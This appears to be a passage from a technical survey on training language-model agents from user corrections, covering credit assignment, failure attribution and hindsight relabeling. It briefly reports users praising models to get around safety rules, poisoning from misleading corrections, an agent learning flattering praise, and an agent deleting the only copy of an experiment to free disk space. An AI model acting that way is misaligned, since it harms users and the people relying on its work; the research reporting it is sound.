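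Part of the problem may be how researchers measure success. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. When asked which of the two revisions was better, a strong language model chose the fixed one in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

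Language models also score MT-Bench and WildBench, so those benchmarks may understate the value of feedback. But the evidence from real conversations is shaky, because another language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed poorly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, kappa was 0.81 and feedback still helped.

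### When SDPO maximizes the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO pursues a reward r that the user has in mind but never states. They assume that users tend to send replies with higher reward:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the reply before taking the answer into account, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the model treats the reply as evidence in exactly the way Bayes' rule requires:

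π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) · p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Dividing by π(y | x), taking logarithms and averaging over the user's possible replies gives

average advantage of the answer = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The last term complicates the result because Z depends on the answer. If every possible reply to an answer has a reward of 2, log Z is also 2 and the average advantage is zero. The average advantage is also zero if every reply has a reward of −2. SDPO therefore maximizes the hidden reward only if the two stated assumptions hold and Z is about the same for every answer.

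Under these assumptions, SDPO also gives the unnoticed deletion at step 22 an advantage of zero, just as the ideal advantage does.

### A vote and a hint

SDPO leaves the meaning of a reply implicit, whereas *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts the evaluative and directive signals separately. The system trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. A judge, a language model given scoring instructions, receives one action by the agent and the user message or tool output that followed.

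For the evaluative signal, the judge votes +1 if the task moved forward, −1 if the user's reply shows an error or the user asks for a change, and 0 if the result is unclear. The trainer can collect several votes and take the majority. A live user replies to only one answer, so GRPO has no group of answers to compare, and the trainer uses the vote itself as the advantage.

The judge also decides whether the response contains anything that could have improved the action. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. "Thanks, looks good" earns a vote but produces no hint. The trainer adds the hint to the original prompt and rescores the old answer, much as in SDPO. The two signals go into a combined loss, the quantity that training reduces:

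combined loss = loss from the vote + loss from the hint

The vote is available more often than the hint, but the hint gives more information about individual tokens. A poor hint can make training unstable by shifting the probabilities too sharply, and OpenClaw-RL has two safeguards against this.

One method is to choose among three candidate hints. At each position in the old answer, the trainer lists the four most likely tokens without the hint and the four most likely with it, then counts how many tokens appear on both lists. It picks the hint with the most overlap across the whole answer, which favours hints that would change the answer modestly. In tests with Qwen3-32B, training took an average of 12.5 sessions to teach users' preferences with hints selected this way, 15.8 with votes alone and 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, so random hints were no better than none.

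The other safeguard is clipping, which limited each log-ratio to between −1 and +1 in the personal-assistant experiments, so the comma's −3.00 would become −1. The trainer then gives more weight to the tokens the model was likely to choose.

### Sessions needed to learn a preference

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the method with three users, all simulated by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework help that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted warm ones. Each session began with a fixed request that did not mention the preference. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. These are averages over five trials:

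| Method | One model trained on all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either alone. It beat the memory systems only when the users shared a model. With separate models, the averages were almost equal, and the student's preference took 19.2 sessions to train, compared with 13.4 with Mem0. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. Sharing a model may also help because the system updates it after every 16 examples, and three users working at once supply those examples faster.

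The simulated users also made the problem easy, because each kept the same preference throughout and the agent's latest response showed whether it had met that preference. For example, the teaching assistant's test was whether the comments reached 100 tokens. Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried the votes in longer agent tasks, alongside rewards for the final result. However, the personal-assistant experiments did not test whether a reply can expose a mistake made many steps earlier.

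### Storing corrections in memory

A memory system saves a note about the correction, which the agent can look up when it gets a similar task. The model's weights, its adjustable numbers, don't change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can learn this way in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

The agents attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each, and all of them could search about 700 policy documents. One version had no memory. A second learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A program found where the agent's actions diverged from that sequence, and the agent then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

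With the open-weights model Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. On the first attempt, when the memory was empty, the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks. By the fourth attempt, the version with corrections solved 23. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Because the tasks repeated, these results show that the agents handled familiar situations better, but are weak evidence about new kinds of task. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, and the feedback was always right.

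The agent learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone, but applied them less reliably. After solving a task, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts alone and 65% with corrections. The manager's complaint about the euro figures is closer to a verdict because it doesn't include a correct sequence of actions to compare with the agent's.

Memory has practical advantages over changing weights, which requires training equipment and new safety tests and may make the model forget other skills. A developer can read a rule, delete it, or give it to another model. When Mistral Large used the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, its success rate rose to 28.9%, higher than with its own rules. But a stored rule helps only if the agent looks it up and recognises that it applies, and it takes up space in the prompt.

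In the sales report example, the correction "use the March rates" belongs in memory because it will be wrong in April. Training makes more sense for a general habit, such as asking before deleting data. Tablan and colleagues did not train any weights, so the near tie in the OpenClaw-RL experiments is the more direct comparison.

### Users who are wrong, change their minds or like flattery

Suppose the manager misreads a column and writes that a correct figure is wrong. Under SDPO, the model uses that message as a guide, so if it defers to the manager, the correct figure will become less likely. The formula has no separate check on whether the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns from them directly, and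 call for stronger filtering of the training data.

A user's change of mind can look like a complaint. If the manager asks for a report in euros and later wants dollars, the first report was still right when the agent wrote it. OpenClaw-RL nevertheless instructs its judge to treat a request for a change as negative feedback. SDPO handles a complete change of subject better. When a user asked for an email and then posed a multiplication problem, the advantages it assigned to the email were close to zero.

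Requests to revise the same answer are harder to interpret. After a user asked for a more formal version of an email, SDPO gave words such as "Hey" and "Quick" large negative advantages, which would make future work emails more formal. That helps if the user always wants formal emails, but not if only this recipient required one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. As an example of feedback that didn't, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

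Users may also reward behavior that does not help with the task. The simulated teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". Before training, one comment on a student's work gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, the agent wrote several lines of praise with emojis and congratulated the student for not dividing by four. The agent had learned the teacher's preference, but the reward did not measure whether the comments helped the student.

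Real users can reward worse behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied chats from a site where people compare models and found that many of the requests followed by praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

### Why the manager's complaint lands on step 40

Even a correct and sincere reply can train the wrong step. OpenClaw-RL's judge is given only one action and the response to it, and is instructed to score a successful tool result positively. At step 6, the agent opens the wrong exchange-rate file without an error, so that step would get +1. Deleting the rows at step 22 also succeeds and would get +1. The user complains after the agent delivers the report at step 40, so step 40 would get the −1 and any hint.

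SDPO would also attach the complaint to step 40 if a trainer applied it one step at a time. It would rescore a message such as "The report is ready" with the complaint in the prompt. By then the figures are already wrong, so the agent would mostly learn to describe its reports more cautiously.

A trainer could instead treat everything since the manager's last message as one long answer. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. They score each user reaction as +1, 0 or −1 and compare it with reactions at the same point in other runs of the task. They give the resulting advantage to every token the agent wrote since the previous user message, and add it to an advantage based on the final result.

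Across nine sets of customer-service tasks with simulated users, training on the user's next message raised average success by 5.91 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10.22 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with training on final results alone. In a single-run test, assigning each user reaction to the neighbouring stretch of work instead of its own eliminated the gain.

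This would apply the manager's complaint to step 6, but it would assign equal blame to all 40 steps. If the manager had also written after step 38 to ask for page numbers, the later complaint about the euro figures would not reach step 6. It would apply only to steps 39 and 40, because the method does not pass reactions back past the previous message.

Real logs have the same problem. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained on conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, using both purchases and replies. They discarded replies that changed the topic and attached every other reply to the turn just before it. Liu, Zhang and Choi also assume that feedback concerns the latest answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

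The assumption will probably become less accurate as agents work longer between messages. Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that this reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often.

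A more promising approach is to read the whole run before rescoring any step. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that invented a customer's identity details and used them in a search, which returned only "user not found". A teacher that saw just this result put most of the blame on the invented details. When the teacher also had a diagnosis based on the whole run, it shifted the blame to the decision to run that search at all.

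In this method, the model reads the finished run and writes a short diagnosis for each step, which the teacher uses to rescore that step. On retail customer-service tasks, a small model trained this way succeeded 34.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% when the teacher saw only the immediate result. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty.

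## Finding the responsible step far back in a run

Any of 40 steps could have led to the complaint about the euro figures. To find the responsible step, a trainer can ask a person or a model to read the log and identify it. They can also compare how often the agent takes an action in runs that draw a complaint with how often it takes that action across all runs. Or they can go back to a suspected step, try a different action there, and see whether the complaint goes away.

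### Asking someone to name the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake in a failed run such that the run would have succeeded if the mistake had been corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If a run has several, they blame the earliest. In the sales report that is step 6, if success means the manager has no complaint.

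The Who&When benchmark has 184 logs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o was best at finding the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the responsible step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

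Newer methods do better. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, report these percentages for naming the exact step:

| Method | Automatically assembled teams (up to 10 steps) | Hand-built team (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

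CHIEF has a language model build a graph of causes from the log. ReCast runs the log through a language model and uses a small trained network to pick out the faulty step from the model's internal activations at each step. Only 58 runs in this test come from the hand-built team, so 33.3% is about 19 correct answers.

Scores are lower on longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps. The median fault came 48 steps before the end. Their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. Human annotators also had trouble. Two people labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts resolved these disagreements for the benchmark, but a trainer who asks one person to find the fault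 has no second label to compare and no expert review.

The answer also depends on what counts as a fault. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, look for the first mistake and judge each step only on what the agent knew at the time. If the folder held two exchange-rate files and nothing showed which was current, picking the wrong one would not be a mistake by this standard, though it could still be a decisive error. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labeled first mistakes did better.

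Annotators usually judge causes from the log alone. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, they decided which step caused the failure without rerunning the task with that step changed. A high score therefore means that a method agrees with careful annotators, who may be wrong about the cause.

Who&When and LongRCA Bench also take only one step per run as the answer, so a perfect method would return step 6 and leave out the deleted rows at step 22. Rahman and colleagues had annotators mark every step of their software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect, which is closer to what the manager needs. They found serious harm even in runs that passed the final check. One agent ran out of disk space and made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

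### High scores from inserted errors

Some benchmarks create failures by inserting an error into a run, so the researchers know where it is. On one of these, Who&When Pro, ReCast found the faulty step 91.4% of the time after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason to be cautious about such scores. In one of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, the agent writes down its reasoning at every step up to and including the inserted error, but not afterward. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the later steps also contained reasoning. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost 4.2 points after the same change.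 Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so nobody knows how much of its score depends on clues like this.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. On Who&When, always naming the first step scores 16.1% for the automatically assembled teams and 1.7% for the hand-built one, so ReCast clearly beats at least that rule.

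### What the result reveals about an earlier action

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, assign credit without asking anyone to read the log. They use the probability that the agent took an action, given how the run turned out. Let π be the action's probability beforehand and h its probability once the return Z is known. If the wrong exchange-rate file is more common in runs that draw a complaint than in runs overall, h is higher than π for those runs. By Bayes' rule,

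h / π = P(Z | situation, action) / P(Z | situation)

The advantage is the average return after the action minus the average return in that situation. Runs that took the action give the first average directly. They can also give the second, if the trainer multiplies each return by π/h to undo the action's effect on how often that return occurs:

average return in the situation = average of (π/h) · Z, over runs that took the action

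Subtracting the second average from the first gives

advantage = average of (1 − π/h) · Z, over runs that took the action

Suppose a run drew a complaint, so Z = −1, and the agent had a 30% chance of taking the action, so π = 0.3:

| h | π/h | Credit, (1 − π/h) · Z | How common the action is in runs with a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | More common than usual |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | As common as usual |
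| 0.2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Less common than usual |

The formula has no term for distance, so a fault 34 steps back can get full blame. The wrong file draws a complaint 95% of the time, compared with 25% for reports in general, so h/π is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. Each complaint gives the step a credit of −0.74. In the remaining 5% of cases the return is 0, so the average is −0.70, which matches the advantage calculated earlier for that file.

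Like the ideal advantage, the formula gives zero credit to the page numbers and to a deletion that the manager never notices. A deletion that makes complaints less likely falls in the last row of the table, so it gets positive credit even in a failed run.

*Hindsight-DICE* (2023) explains that an action loses credit when the outcome makes it look less likely. This is right for a positive return, but with a return of −1 the same action gains credit.

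Which outcome gets a return of zero also matters. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for an accepted report and 0 for a complaint. The true advantage of the wrong file is still −0.70, but every run with a complaint gives the step a credit of 0. All the blame comes from the one run in twenty where the wrong file goes unnoticed, which gets a credit of −14. If the wrong file always drew a complaint, it would never get any blame. The proof excludes this case by requiring that the action can occur with every possible return. The right file would still gain credit from successful runs, but a trainer who wants to learn from complaints should give them a nonzero return.

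### Estimating h

We can't tell from one complaint how common the wrong file is among runs with complaints. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a second model on finished runs to predict each action from the situation and the return. In one of their small test problems, the first choice decides the final reward, but the steps in between look identical and add random rewards. The version that uses the return did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. A version that uses later situations instead of the return performed best with the noise.

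The estimate of h also has to change as the agent learns, because each update changes how often the agent takes each action, and therefore changes h. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022), the exact h gave significantly better results than an ordinary policy gradient on all three test problems, but the learned estimate lagged behind the changing policy. Extra training on runs from a different policy could make it worse. This is a problem for delayed corrections because a newer version of the agent may be in use by the time the manager writes. Schubert found that building the current policy into the estimate reduced the lag.

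*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a generalisation that lets a trainer base h on any property of the future, not only the return. For the sales report, that property could be whether the complaint mentions the euro figures, which would separate complaints about those figures from complaints about the layout.

Too much detail causes a different problem. If h depends on the whole finished report, and the report has page numbers, the agent must have added them, so h for that step is 1 whether or not the page numbers had anything to do with the complaint. COCOA, a 2023 method by Meulemans and colleagues, estimates how much each action contributed to the reward or to the features of the outcome that affect the reward. Chakrabarti and Indurthi explain in *RELACE* (2026) that this addresses the problems of using detailed future situations.

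RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) assigns credit without using h. It trains a network to predict the final return from the run so far, and credits each step with the change in that prediction. With perfect predictions, step 6 would get −0.70 and the page numbers would get zero.

### What the agent did and what it should have done

SDPO makes a similar before-and-after comparison, but it uses the complaint as advice about what to do, while h uses it as evidence of what the agent did. For a faulty action, the complaint therefore lowers the probability in SDPO and raises it in h.

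Suppose again that the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong file. A complaint raises the chance that it did so to 60%, which is h. A model that reads the complaint and chooses again might pick that file only 5% of the time. The table shows what happens when a trainer puts each probability into each formula:

| Probability after the complaint | Hindsight credit, (1 − π/h) · Z | SDPO's log-ratio |
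|---|---|---|
| 0.60, that the agent picked the wrong file | −0.50 | +0.69 |
| 0.05, that an advised model would pick it | +5.00 | −1.79 |

Each formula penalises the wrong file only when it uses the probability meant for it. If the probabilities are swapped, training would reinforce the fault. The risk is greatest when a trainer estimates h by adding the outcome to a language model's prompt, because the model may treat the outcome as advice. The problem matters less in successful runs, because a helpful action tends to become more likely whether or not the model treats the outcome as advice.

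### Rerunning from a suspected step

A rerun tests a cause directly. The trainer restores everything to its state just before step 6, opens the other exchange-rate file, lets the agent finish and checks the report. Zhang proves that the average difference in results between two actions is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect, as long as both start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. The estimate is specific to that alternative action and that agent, since a more careful agent might have noticed the wrong rates at step 30. Zhang also recommends repeating the same action several times to see how much the results vary without any change.

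VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, applies the replay method described earlier at points throughout a mathematical solution. A rollout tree takes less computation because several continuations share the same beginning.

Even so, testing long runs takes a lot of computation. Eight reruns from each of the 40 steps in the sales report would take 6,560 further steps, 164 times the original run, and produce 320 reports. Testing only step 6, with eight reruns for each file, takes 560 steps and produces 16 reports. That is enough if the wrong file draws complaints 95% of the time and the right one 2%. But if a fault raised the complaint rate from 20% to 30%, the trainer would need about 290 reports for each action to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

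If the chance of success drops sharply at a single step, a trainer can find that step by repeatedly halving the range, testing at most about six points in a 40-step run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports reruns from successive points in coding tasks. In one run on the scikit-learn software library, the agent always succeeded when restarted from the beginning, but its chance of success dropped suddenly at step 19 of 47. In other runs the chance fell gradually, so no single step caused the failure.

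Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent had emailed the report to a customer, the trainer could not restore the customer's inbox and should not send 16 more versions. The trainer could rerun the task in a copy of the company's systems with a simulated mail server, but any reply from the simulated customer would be a guess. Without such a copy, they could only rerun the part of the task before the email and rely on the log for the rest.

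The manager is also unlikely to read even 16 reports. A trainer could turn the complaint into an automatic check that recalculates the euro column from the right exchange rates. The trainer could then use one complaint to grade any number of reruns, but the check would cover only what the manager complained about. A rerun that used the right file but left out the rows would pass. Asking the manager to look closely at two or three passing reports would give them another chance to notice the missing rows.

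### Comparing runs that reach the same situation

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), by Feng and colleagues, gets some of the benefit of reruns from runs the trainer already has. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its formula for the steps at which several runs of the same task show the agent an identical observation:

step advantage = (return from this step − mean return from that observation) / standard deviation

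Suppose all eight runs of the sales report reach the folder with the two exchange-rate files, and two of them pick the wrong one. Ignoring discounting, GiGPO's comparison of these choices gives the wrong one −1.73 and the right one 0.58, the same values as under GRPO. From then on, the two failed runs contain different euro figures from the other six, so GiGPO compares their later steps only with each other. Both runs ended in a complaint, so this comparison gives those steps zero. GiGPO adds the value from each comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If the two parts have equal weight, choosing the wrong file gets −3.46 in total, and later steps in the failed runs, such as adding the page numbers, get −1.73.

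Like GRPO, GiGPO requires several runs of the same task. It also requires matching observations, which are less common in open-ended work. Even then, identical observations can follow different histories. If the agent adds page numbers from a menu that doesn't show the figures, GiGPO will group the good and bad runs together and again penalize the step that added the page numbers.

### Results with language-model agents

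*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses the agent's own language model to estimate how relevant each action was. HCAPO adds the successful final state to the prompt and rescores every earlier action. Actions that score above the run's average get more of the final reward. HCAPO adds the result to the GRPO advantage and ignores any negative adjustment in a successful run.

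With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO achieved a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15 steps, it achieved 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. Sharing credit between neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that HCAPO never calculates an action's probability without the outcome, so a routine action can score well just because it was always likely. Their method, RELACE, scores each action with and without the outcome and uses the ratio of the two scores to weight the returns. It then compares runs that reached the same observation, as GiGPO does.

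Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment (GACA) combines GRPO's advantage with GiGPO's step advantage, and gives the step advantage more weight when the agent's response was unusually improbable. These are success rates with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |
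| GACA | 96.9% | 81.0% |

These figures come from different training set-ups, so small differences mean little. GiGPO reached 93.3% on ALFWorld with a newer version of the software and a longer history in the prompt. GACA's ALFWorld figure is the best of many checkpoints of a single trained model, which scored 92.2% halfway through training.

A test in GACA gives clearer evidence that the choice of steps matters. Shuffling its measure of improbability among the steps of each run reduced success on ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%. The shuffled version used the same two advantages but combined them at the wrong steps.

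In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on longer search tasks. As its context fills up, the agent writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers important. The trainer then looks for similar cited turns in other runs of the same task. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite it, and it can get extra blame if at least two failed runs and no successful runs cite it. If both kinds of run cite the turn, the trainer leaves its advantage unchanged.

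On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven more correct answers. The method also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research questions.

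None of these experiments used human corrections. ALFWorld and WebShop have programs that check the result, and on BrowseComp-Plus a language model compared the answers with known ones. Most other tests of credit assignment for agents also rely on automatic checks, so they provide little evidence of how the methods would handle a correction that is late, incomplete or mistaken.

RELACE is particularly weak on failed runs. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that its hindsight weights multiply the final reward, so they have no effect when the reward is 0. Comparisons with successful runs can still assign blame to the steps of a failed run, but the weights do not help to find the fault. Giving complaints a reward of −1 would give the weights an effect. But if the model then treated the complaint as advice, the wrong file would get a low weight and so too little blame.

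### Steps that accompany a failure without causing it

An action can be common in failed runs because something earlier went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent was 11 to 14 times more likely to make an error right after another error. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but most of them resulted from earlier errors.

Suppose an agent loads the wrong exchange rates, sees strange totals, and opens last month's report to compare. Agents with the right rates seldom need to do this. If a trainer only counts how often this check appears in failed and successful runs, the check will look harmful, and training will discourage it even though it is sensible.

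The exact hindsight formula avoids this mistake because π and h refer to the same situation. Among runs that have already loaded the wrong file, the comparison is no more common in those that draw a complaint than in those that don't, and it may be less common. This protection weakens when a method matches actions from different situations, or when the log omits something that affected both the action and the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that RELACE's weights measure relevance to the outcome, not causal contribution. A trainer would have to rerun the task from that point without the comparison to find out whether it did any harm.

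### Two faults that matter only together

Suppose the agent can run a check at step 30 that catches and corrects outdated exchange rates. The manager complains only if the agent picks the wrong file at step 6 and also skips the check.

If the agent makes each mistake half the time, the expected return at the start is −0.25. Picking the wrong file lowers it to −0.5, and skipping the check lowers it further to −1. The advantages are therefore −0.25 and −0.5, so an accurate estimate gives both steps negative credit. But if a benchmark's correct answer is the earliest decisive error, only step 6 would count, and a trainer who corrected just that step would never teach the agent to run the check.

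Reruns have the opposite problem because correcting either step prevents the complaint, which makes each step seem responsible for the whole −1. Shapley values average a step's effect over every order in which the trainer could correct the faults, so they would assign half to each.

Yin and colleagues assume that each turn contributes to the result independently, which is not true here. Some successful runs also pick the wrong file, and others skip the check. If those runs cite these steps, Self-Credit gives neither step any extra blame.

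A stricter manager might complain about either the wrong file or the deleted rows. If the trainer reruns the task with the right file and the agent still deletes the rows, the manager still complains. The same happens if the agent keeps the rows but uses the wrong file, so each step seems harmless when the trainer changes it alone. The trainer would have to change both together, but a 40-step run has 780 possible pairs, so they first need a short list of likely steps from someone who has read the log.

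## Relabeling a failed run with a goal it did reach

A failed run can be useful even if nobody finds the faulty step, because it may have succeeded at some other task. Suppose the file the agent picked at step 6 held last year's exchange rates. The manager wanted current ones, but the run still shows how to prepare a report at last year's rates, which somebody might request to compare sales without the effect of currency movements. Researchers call this change of goal hindsight relabeling. Hindsight credit assignment, in contrast, keeps the original goal.

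### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare the idea to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their method, HER, needs an agent whose policy takes the goal g as an input along with the situation, written π(a | s, g). After each run, the trainer does the following:

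1. Store every step with the original goal and the reward it earned.
2. Choose a goal g′ that the run did reach. In the simplest version this is the final state.
3. Recompute the reward of every step as if g′ had been the goal, and store this second copy.
4. Train on a random mixture of both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. If one part of an agent sets subgoals for another, a trainer can relabel those subgoals too.

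Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step to match a random target pattern and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it does. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, so an untrained agent practically never sees any other reward. Relabeling makes the run's final pattern the target, so the run now contains a success. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the task with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with HER.

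### Finding a label for work done in language

Relabeling is easy in the bit-flipping task because the final state is itself a goal. It is almost as easy in arithmetic, where *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target in the prompt to the result the model reached. Most requests are harder to relabel. As *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) points out, "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow" can both fit the same outcome, and no fixed rule turns an outcome into an instruction.

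*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for language models that avoids the problem by scripting the new instruction. If the model gets a reasoning problem wrong, the method pairs its answer with an instruction to give a wrong answer and trains the model on that pair. It also makes the answer less likely under other instructions. On 12 reasoning tasks, the method beat PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, by 11.2% and a method that learns only from correct answers by 32.6%.

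Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels the failed runs of agents that use websites and software tools. One language model lists what the run achieved and writes a request that it would satisfy. A second model, from a different developer, checks the match. Ding started with 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and the two models accepted new requests for 71.5% of the failures. These are the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 other WebArena tasks:

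| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Failed runs with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabeled runs, without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Relabeled runs, with all checks | 26.5% |

Even labeling runs with random requests worked better than using successful runs alone, so part of the gain probably comes from seeing more examples of how to operate a website. The correct labels account for the rest. Relabeling all 3,000 runs cost about $3.

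Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel runs while a robot is still training. When every run in a GRPO group fails, they get a signal by giving the group a new instruction that some of the runs satisfy. A model that can interpret video writes the instruction from one failed run, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot only moved about. The model then scores every run in the group against that instruction and can mark a run as unclear. In a test with a physical robot arm, the task was to put a green container in a bowl. At first the arm never succeeded, and it often grabbed a roll of tape instead. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% with GRPO alone.

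The robot chose its actions while following a different instruction, so the policy-gradient update needs a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. This product shrinks very fast. If each of 40 steps in the sales report were half as likely under the new request, the product would be about 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues found a median product of 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and training with the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabeling. They instead use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94. This introduces a small bias but keeps the signal usable.

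### Rewriting the run as well as the goal

Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, also change the steps. Their method, ECHO, asks a language model which goals the agent could have reached given what it saw, and to write a short workflow for each. If memory already holds a workflow for one of these goals, ECHO keeps the shorter one. The agent reads these workflows in later tasks, and its weights don't change.

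In one example from Hu and colleagues, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. ECHO stored three steps for fetching the star. They tested this in ten small grid worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. In each world, the agent was asked 16 times to fetch a random object, with up to 64 steps per attempt. ECHO earned 80% more reward than an agent without memory and 42% more than the next best method.

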